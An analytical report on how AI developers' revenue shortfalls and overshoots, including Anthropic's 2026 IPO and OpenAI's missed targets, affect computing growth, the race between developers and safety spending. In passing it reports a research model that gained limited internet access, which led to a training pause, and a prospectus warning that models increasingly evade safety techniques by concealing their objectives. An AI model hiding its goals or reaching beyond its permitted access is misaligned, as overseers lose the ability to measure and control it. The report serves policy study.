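Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. It raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share* (2026) reports that it sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. The original plan would have raised $61 billion at the midpoint of the price range. Investors therefore gave Anthropic about $20 billion more, as much as OpenAI was still trying to raise in total.

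Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so the sale brought its total to roughly $210 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its listing in June, though it also has to pay for rockets and satellites. The $10 billion that OpenAI cut from its round is small compared with these sums.

OpenAI and Anthropic drew partly on different pools of money, because anyone with a brokerage account could buy Anthropic's shares, while OpenAI was selling privately to a few large investors. It would therefore be too strong to say that the money moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's listing also came two weeks before the December report, so it is not evidence of how investors responded to that report.

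In October, confusion over whether OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion unsettled AI shares, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). Less than six weeks later, Anthropic priced its shares above the proposed range. This is a rough test, but doubts about OpenAI's revenue evidently did not stop investors from paying for another developer's computing.

The rental price of AI chips is a better guide to whether a shortfall is confined to one developer. Rents should hold steady if OpenAI's customers move to Anthropic, because Anthropic will need the capacity that OpenAI no longer does, but they should fall if demand drops across the industry. In early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips, a few months after Anthropic had paid a premium for short-term capacity. Rents can also fall because suppliers have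 added capacity, so falling rents are a warning sign of a general shortfall rather than proof of one.

### If computing grows more slowly everywhere

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) modelled how a slowdown in computing would affect AI capabilities. It measured capabilities by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person needs for the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's computing for research and training also grew exponentially.

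In the model, the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so a better algorithm works like extra chips. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing. After a short adjustment, the growth rates settle into a fixed proportion:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of computing.

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training computing rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental computing rises by 1%. Both are constants, so halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon, which then doubles every 14 months instead of every 7. Moving from day-long tasks to month-long ones takes about 4.4 doublings, or 31 months at the old pace and 61 months at the slower one.

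The paper tests one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the amount of computing differs. As predicted, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computing, and a single slope fitted both families well. The estimated slope, γ, is about 0.45, so doubling the training computing lengthens the tasks a model can do by about 37%. Gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the paper doesn't treat the results from two families as decisive.

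In OpenAI's own spending forecast from September 2025, computing grows at its past pace until about 2028 and then slows. Under that forecast, the model projects that AI agents will reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

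If returns to computing diminish, and the levelling off may be a sign that they do, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The most debatable assumption is that AI systems cannot speed up AI research without more computing. Developers are betting that they can. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the whole business depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. If that works with the chips a developer already has, slower growth in computing would delay capabilities by much less than this assumption implies.

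The forecast applies even if OpenAI's plans succeed, because those plans already included a slowdown. A shortfall would deepen it. OpenAI has since raised its plans, but they still include a slowdown. In early 2026 it projected training costs of $32 billion for that year, about $65 billion for 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Spending would therefore double in 2027 and then, if it grows at a steady rate, rise by only about 31% a year, though cheaper computing would offset part of the slowdown.

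A single bad year would do much less damage than a lasting slowdown. OpenAI's computing and its time horizon grew at almost the same rate in the past, so in the model, a developer that falls 30% short of its planned computing but keeps the same growth rate afterwards ends up only about four months behind.

### Developers that depend less on their own revenue

A shortfall at every developer would hurt some more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise outside capital to compete, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI from the profits of older businesses, as Mauboussin and Callahan point out. If investors stopped funding AI developers, those three could keep training models and might buy chips and data centres more cheaply. A government that pays for computing for military or strategic reasons doesn't need sales. The race would probably slow and have different leaders.

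In a general shortfall, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose some of their computing customers, and their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would fall in value. Their shareholders might then demand that they spend less on AI.

An overshoot at OpenAI could also hurt Google, Amazon and Meta. Epoch AI notes that these companies now collect most of the advertising and shopping revenue OpenAI hopes to win, and that fierce competition for it might force them to scale back their own AI investments.

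### What followed the overshoots of 2026

If the loop works as described, higher revenue in 2026 should have led to larger computing orders, new competitors and faster construction. There is good evidence of larger orders but poor evidence of the other two.

OpenAI raised both its revenue projections and its computing plans during the year:

| OpenAI's projection | February 2026 | July 2026 | Increase |
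|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | about $36 billion | 20% |
| Revenue in 2030 | $284 billion | $350 billion | 23% |
| Computing through 2030 | about $600 billion | $750 billion to $856 billion | 25% to 43% |

The lower July figure for computing comes from OODA Loop's *OpenAI's planned cloud spending hits $750 billion* (2026), which attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. Stan gives the higher figure and cautions that it may include infrastructure that the February figure left out. According to The Decoder, internal documents from February listed $665 billion for training and running models, so the July figures are only 13% to 29% higher.

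OpenAI's sales cannot fully explain its larger orders, because the company was missing monthly sales targets in early 2026. It may have been responding to Anthropic's growth as much as to its own. The link between sales and orders is clearer at Anthropic, whose minimum purchase commitments grew nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026 while its revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. Cause and effect run both ways, because Anthropic could not have sold so much without more computing.

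A developer's orders can also grow faster than its own spending. Between May and July, OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan explains that spending on computing can rise while the burn falls because partners pay so much of the cost. In that case, the partners would bear part of a later shortfall.

New competitors are harder to find. Google and Amazon both released well-received models in late 2026, but they were developing AI before the revenue boom and did not need the boom to pay for their models. Among companies that mainly develop AI, You and Bye found no other company close to the two leaders.

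Construction did not speed up either, since large data centres still opened months late and power remained scarce. In the short run, an overshoot therefore raises the price of computing more than the amount available. Most of the extra capacity ordered in 2026 will open in 2027 or later, so we won't know until then whether it speeds up AI development.

### Capacity announced to deter rivals

A developer may announce large orders for a reason unrelated to its sales. Mauboussin and Callahan counted about 15 infrastructure deals that OpenAI announced in 2025 and speculate that some were meant to discourage competitors. They draw on business strategy professor Michael Porter's description of a "preemptive strategy", in which a company tries to secure so much of a future market that rivals decide not to expand or enter.

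Suppose a market can profitably support ten data centres and a company announces that it will build seven. If a rival then built the five it was planning, prices would fall and both companies would lose money. A rival that believes the announcement therefore builds three or stays out, but one that thinks the first company can pay for only four goes ahead with all five. Deterrence depends on whether rivals believe the company can pay for what it announced, and a missed revenue target makes them doubt it. Contracts that the company cannot cancel make its plan more believable, but they also make a revenue shortfall more expensive.

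Porter considered the strategy risky because a company commits its money before it knows how large the market will be. He warned that if rivals build anyway, the outcome can be "disastrous warfare". AI developers seem closer to that outcome than to successful deterrence. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all raised their investment forecasts during 2025, and Anthropic signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026. Companies that can fund their investments from their own profits are particularly hard to deter.

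A simpler explanation for the orders is that developers needed the capacity, as Anthropic's shortage in 2026 suggests. Outsiders cannot easily tell this motive from deterrence. But a company that wants to deter rivals has one more reason to publish a high revenue projection, because rivals will expect it to build seven data centres only if they believe in the sales that would pay for them.

### A model of the race

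Money affects the risks from AI partly by changing how closely developers compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

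A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk x of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1 ÷ n among n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

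s = μ ÷ (e × n).

With μ and the enmity e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. If the enmity is halved, two teams can choose complete safety.

When all capabilities are public, the capability gap between the top two teams determines the risk. The leader always wins, and it can maintain a safety level equal to that gap divided by the enmity, e. The table applies this rule to three imaginary developers with an enmity of 1.

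| Financial shock | Capabilities | Gap between the top two | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.30 | 70% |
| The leader loses 0.20 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.10 | 90% |
| The second developer loses 0.20 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Every developer loses a third | 0.60, 0.40, 0.33 | 0.20 | 80% |
| The third developer gains 0.35 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.05 | 95% |

A shortfall can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which developer has it. If Anthropic leads and OpenAI is second, a shortfall at OpenAI widens the gap and makes the race safer, at least until Google or another developer takes second place. If OpenAI leads, the same shortfall makes the race more dangerous. An overshoot raises the risk if the developer is catching up and lowers it if the developer is already in the lead.

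Finances also affect the number of teams. A shortfall may push weak developers to merge or give up, which usually lowers the risk, while a boom attracts more developers. The model's one exception is that extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

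Enmity can change too. A developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing has more to lose from a rival's success, because it could go bankrupt if the rival takes its customers. A shortfall among heavily committed developers could therefore make them less careful even as it reduced their number. Disclosure can also affect the race, since a company that lists its shares has to publish its revenue and computing contracts, and in the model the race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability.

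Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model leaves out much that matters for a financial shock. The teams in it have no regulators and no customers who might punish an unsafe product, and their capability depends on luck rather than money. The model also doesn't include time, so it doesn't account for the extra years of safety research that slower growth in computing might allow. Those years could reduce the risk even if the gap between the leading developers narrowed.

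## What financial results do to safety spending and release decisions

In other industries, financial pressure tends to make companies somewhat less careful. AI developers have too short a record to show whether the same is true of them. OpenAI twice paused some of the work on its most capable models between August and October 2026, but its sales were growing fast at the time and stalled only afterwards. The best-documented cases of hurried safety testing come from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year.

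### Rival hypotheses

Missing a financial target could make a developer less careful. Safety research, testing and security cost money now, and much of their benefit is in preventing accidents, so managers can cut them without hurting next quarter's sales. A developer that is behind its target also has a reason to release a new model early, because the model brings in revenue only once customers can use it.

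But a shortfall could reduce risk. A developer with less money trains fewer and smaller models, which gives safety researchers more time. If it is losing customers, it may also depend more on the trust of those who remain, and an unsafe release could drive them away.

Revenue above the forecast could also either help or hurt safety. Extra revenue can pay for more safety staff, and a company with plenty of cash can postpone a launch without risking bankruptcy. But the same money pays for larger models, and higher sales make waiting more expensive. If a new model adds 10% to sales, a month's delay would have cost Anthropic about $38 million in sales at its average monthly level in 2025 and about $570 million at its level in the third quarter of 2026.

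A company's lead over its rivals matters too. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer with a large lead can take more precautions and still win, regardless of its finances.

### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared workplace injuries with how closely companies met stock market analysts' profit forecasts. Companies that meet or just beat a forecast are more likely than others to have manipulated their results to do so, according to Caskey and Ozel's own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). They may therefore also have made cuts to meet the forecast.

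Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat its forecast, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), MEC&F Expert Engineers' repost of an article by the two researchers. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 US companies, excluding financial firms and regulated industries. The companies with more injuries had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts to spending that managers can easily adjust.

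Companies that just met their forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. If busy periods alone caused the injuries, the companies that did best should have had the most. The pattern suggests that the danger is greatest when a target is just within reach, because a small saving can then determine whether the company meets it.

Debt and a lack of cash put a different kind of pressure on companies. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) studied 43,721 yearly records from workplaces at 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Debt was not associated with injuries in earlier years, which makes it less likely that companies borrowed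 because of the cost of injuries.

Companies with less cash also had more injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let US companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due had to find cash when banks were hardly lending.
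- During the 2000s, changing oil prices affected how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

The researchers matched each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one and compared how their injury rates changed. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers the injury rate by about 8% to 12%. Each test has weaknesses, and the oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But the tests rely on three unrelated events, so a single alternative explanation would have to fit all three.

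Cohn and Wardlaw discuss a conflicting 2003 paper, in which Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Their sample was small, and a company can cut spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule an inspector would check.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a closer comparison for AI because their accidents can kill customers and bystanders. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7.4% lower. At early-1980s accident rates, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

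The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so the link probably isn't due to good managers being better at both profit and safety. The effect was strongest at small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the aviation regulator may watch them more closely.

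Earlier studies found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, though their samples were small. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Madsen found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than their profit goal. For every 10% by which results differed from the goal, an accident was 7% less likely.

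Rose's method assumed that accidents steadily rise or fall with profit, so it could not have detected Madsen's pattern. Madsen's result agrees better with Caskey and Ozel's, since both studies found the most harm when companies were close to their targets. If AI developers behave the same way, OpenAI's 20% miss in November 2026 is less worrying than a quarter in which one early launch would be enough to reach the target.

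### What carries over to AI

Cohn and Wardlaw argue that companies short of money cut safety spending because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to research on AI alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Long computing contracts also resemble debt. The studies are therefore a reason to expect a developer with large commitments and weak sales to become somewhat less careful.

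The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.35 accidents a year, and even 30 years of data included too few fatal accidents for precise estimates. An AI catastrophe would be rarer still, so researchers can only study substitutes such as the length of testing. Nobody knows how much an extra week of testing reduces the risk.

The studies also measured injuries per hour worked and accidents per flight. An airline that cancels half its flights can take less care on the rest and still have fewer accidents. If a shortfall makes a developer train fewer models and take less care with each, total risk could also fall.

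Incentives also differ between workplace safety and AI safety. Workers in dangerous jobs can demand higher pay, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher. An AI disaster, however, could mostly harm people who have no contract with the developer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover such a disaster. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so its owners do not bear the full cost of the risk.

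Rose's finding about large airlines should not reassure anyone about large AI developers, because airlines had a regulator that could inspect them and enforce its rules. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for mandatory government testing of AI models.

Anthropic's stock market listing puts it under pressure to meet the forecasts that analysts now publish, which is the situation Caskey and Ozel studied. The listing also brings scrutiny. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety when more analysts took part in earnings calls. Analyst coverage may help at Anthropic too, depending on whether its analysts ask about safety as well as sales.

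### How much developers spend on safety

Outsiders cannot measure how safety spending responds to revenue, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish regular figures for safety spending. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gave no number. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies in other industries generally don't track what they spend on workplace safety, which is one reason researchers count injuries instead.

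OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than humans, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products.

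Weak sales are unlikely to explain this, because OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2024. Chips were scarce and customers wanted them, so growth may have made safety research more expensive, since every chip it used could have earned money elsewhere. That supports the more worrying hypothesis about overshoots.

The pledge would have lost importance even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered a share of the computing secured by mid-2023 and not what the company bought later. If a developer's computing triples every year, an amount that starts at 20% of the total falls to less than 1% after three years. It therefore matters whether the amount promised in a new pledge grows with the company's computing.

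Staff numbers are another possible measure. In late November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that make its models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That is about 2% of the 5,300 people the company employed in September, though a larger share of its researchers. We don't know how many employees already worked on safety, so we can't tell whether the move doubled that number or raised it by a tenth.

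Staff numbers will also become a less informative measure of safety work. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A developer could then do more safety work with a smaller team, or keep its team but give it too little computing power. The filing adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline."

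Some safety spending also protects the company's business. Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, keeps dangerous systems away from criminals and stops rivals from stealing an expensive asset. A company under financial pressure would probably cut this security later than research that only benefits outsiders.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus says safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors' and affect revenue growth. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are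 weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a bad quarter, though they do make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told.

The company's voting structure also limits what disappointed shareholders can do. According to Anthropic, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust without a financial stake in the company elects most of the board. A missed target would therefore pressure managers mainly by lowering the share price, which would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it harder for the company to raise money.

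The same structure makes it hard for outsiders to insist on caution. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the risk.

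Cutting safety work can also hurt the business. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its safety mission, and the company warns in its prospectus that some may leave if they think it no longer lives up to that mission, as Nolan reported. But enforcing its usage rules reduces sales. Customers it later found to be breaking those rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. A company struggling to reach a target would have a reason to look for such customers less carefully.

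### Anthropic's choices in a year of fast growth

Two decisions from February 2026 show that a company's finances explain little by themselves. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. President Trump also said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to permit every lawful use of them, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

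The first decision made it easier for Anthropic to keep up with rivals, while the second put its government sales at risk. Anthropic made both decisions in a quarter when it earned more than in all of 2025. Strong sales may have helped it withstand the dispute with the government, but it still did not keep its promise to pause.

In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did so to a limited extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company also postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). Amodei said that the delay would give the company time to improve its security and its models'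 alignment, and that no specific incident had caused it.

Amodei might extend the six-week delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*) reports that he still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether.

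Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, but it had probably already disclosed it in the prospectus, which described a delay of more than a month to protect model weights. Investors who read the prospectus still paid more than the price range Anthropic had first proposed. The delay evidently did not put them off, though the price doesn't show that they valued it.

Anthropic's finances made the delay easier. It had roughly $210 billion after the listing and was ahead of OpenAI in sales. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei first called for a slowdown while his company was winning. Albergotti suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best way to win customers. A developer that was short of computing power in 2026 can also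 use chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers.

None of this shows that the stated reason is false, since a company can have a good safety reason for a delay that also comes at a convenient time. The delay is consistent with the idea that companies are more cautious when they have more money, but a similar decision by a developer that was behind and short of cash would be much stronger evidence of a commitment to safety.

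### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

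The pauses might seem to show how a developer behaves when its sales stall, but the dates do not fit.

| Period in 2026 | OpenAI's run rate | Safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| August | just over $40 billion | two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| September | rising to about $50 billion | training and evaluation of the most capable models stop on 20 September |
| October and November | flat at about $50 billion | training resumes on 1 October; OpenAI publishes new safety rules in November |

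Both pauses began during OpenAI's very strong third quarter, and its managers do not seem to have expected the stall, since they were reportedly still forecasting rapid growth in October. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to interrupt frontier work during a boom, at least after a security failure, but not whether it would do so during a shortfall.

Cause and effect could run the other way, with the pauses hurting later sales. Lost training time might have made GPT-6.2 or other products worse. But Forlini does not mention the pauses in explaining the missed target, and less than four weeks of interrupted work seems too short to explain most of a 20% miss. Outsiders still can't rule out the connection without knowing which models the pauses affected.

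The second pause was probably affordable. OpenAI had planned to spend about $32 billion on training in 2026, or roughly $1 billion every 11 days. Even if every training chip had stood idle, the cost would have been about 7% of the quarter's operating loss. The actual cost was probably lower, since some of those chips could have been used for other work.

OpenAI's behaviour in October and November is more relevant to shortfalls. While its sales were flat, it announced that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is mild evidence that weak sales don't quickly lead to weaker safety rules. But OpenAI had reasons to look careful, since it had just had a serious incident, was trying to raise money and was preparing to list its shares in 2027. A written rule also puts little burden on a company until it delays an important product.

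### Releases under commercial pressure

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the release, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and its safety team had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Staff had also planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

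The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. People familiar with the tests blamed competition for the shorter schedule. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

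These accounts rely largely on unnamed people, some of whom may have disagreed with the company for other reasons. But they suggest that a developer can hurry even when its sales are growing fast, if it fears a rival will overtake it. OpenAI's revenue exceeded projections in 2025, and a scorer who predicted careful testing on that basis would have been wrong.

No equally detailed account exists of a developer rushing a release because it had missed a revenue target. This may be partly because the large developers had few publicly known misses before 2026, so the lack of such accounts is weak evidence that shortfalls are harmless.

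### Whether a developer could afford to wait

Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, a board ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, customer contracts and employees' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company has the formal power to stop a release but can't use it in practice.

Public figures allow a rough version of this test. Anthropic owes its computing suppliers $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, or about $17.4 billion every 90 days. If the delay stopped sales from growing but drove away no existing customers, Anthropic would take in about $16.8 billion over the same 90 days. It could easily cover the shortfall from its cash, even with staff and other bills included.

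OpenAI expects to spend about $145 billion in 2027. If its sales stayed at $50 billion a year and it saved nothing, it would burn about $23 billion in 90 days. The share of its funds this would use depends heavily on when the delay happens:

| Start of the delay | OpenAI's funds | Share used in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $130 billion | 18% |
| End of 2027, after a year of flat sales | $35 billion | 67% |

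The second case is deliberately severe, assuming that OpenAI raises no new money and does not cut its spending. It shows how a shortfall could affect release decisions much later. In late 2026 OpenAI could still afford to hold back an unsafe model. After a year of flat sales, holding one back could threaten the company, even if its managers cared just as much about safety.

### Signs to track

An observer can record several signs before a target is due and compare them afterwards. Much of the information comes from system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them.

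| Sign | What financial pressure might cause | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the end of training and release | a shorter gap | a small update to an existing model |
| Length of outside testing | days instead of weeks | faster, automated tests |
| Safety staff leaving | more resignations, especially of team leaders | better offers from rivals |
| Changes to safety policies | fewer binding promises or more exceptions | new evidence about a risk |
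| Computing for safety research | an unmet or quietly abandoned pledge | cheaper methods |
| Revenue from customers who break usage rules | a larger share | better detection |

The baseline should begin well before the missed target becomes public. OpenAI's managers could see sales stall about two months before the press reported it, so an observer who used October and November as the baseline might be comparing two periods when managers were under pressure. Caskey and Ozel's findings are also a reason to watch the weeks before a quarter ends, when managers can still change the quarter's financial result.

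Small numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a safety team has 100 people and normally loses 15% of them a year, or about four per quarter. If they leave independently, six or more will leave by chance in about 18% of quarters, and eight or more in about 4%. An observer who checks six signs at two companies every quarter makes 48 comparisons a year. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the observer will get two or three false alarms a year on average.

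Even a real change after a missed target may have another cause. A strong new model from a rival can take away a developer's customers and lead the developer to release its own model sooner. Sales would then fall before the developer shortened its testing, but the fall would not have caused the change. A safety incident could similarly drive customers away and make the developer test for longer.

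Comparing two developers helps isolate the effect of a missed target, as comparing matched workplaces did for Cohn and Wardlaw. Suppose outside testing falls from 20 days to 12 at a developer that missed its target, and from 20 to 15 at a rival that met its target. The rival's five-day drop suggests an industry-wide trend, so the miss explains at most about three of the eight days. But OpenAI and Anthropic are poor comparisons for each other, because they compete for the same customers and one company's early release can push the other to hurry.

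Records of individual decisions would be better evidence than any of these signs. Sharma recommends that, before releasing a model, a company record who overrode a safety objection and why. If the recorded reason was a revenue target, an investigator would not have to infer it from dates.
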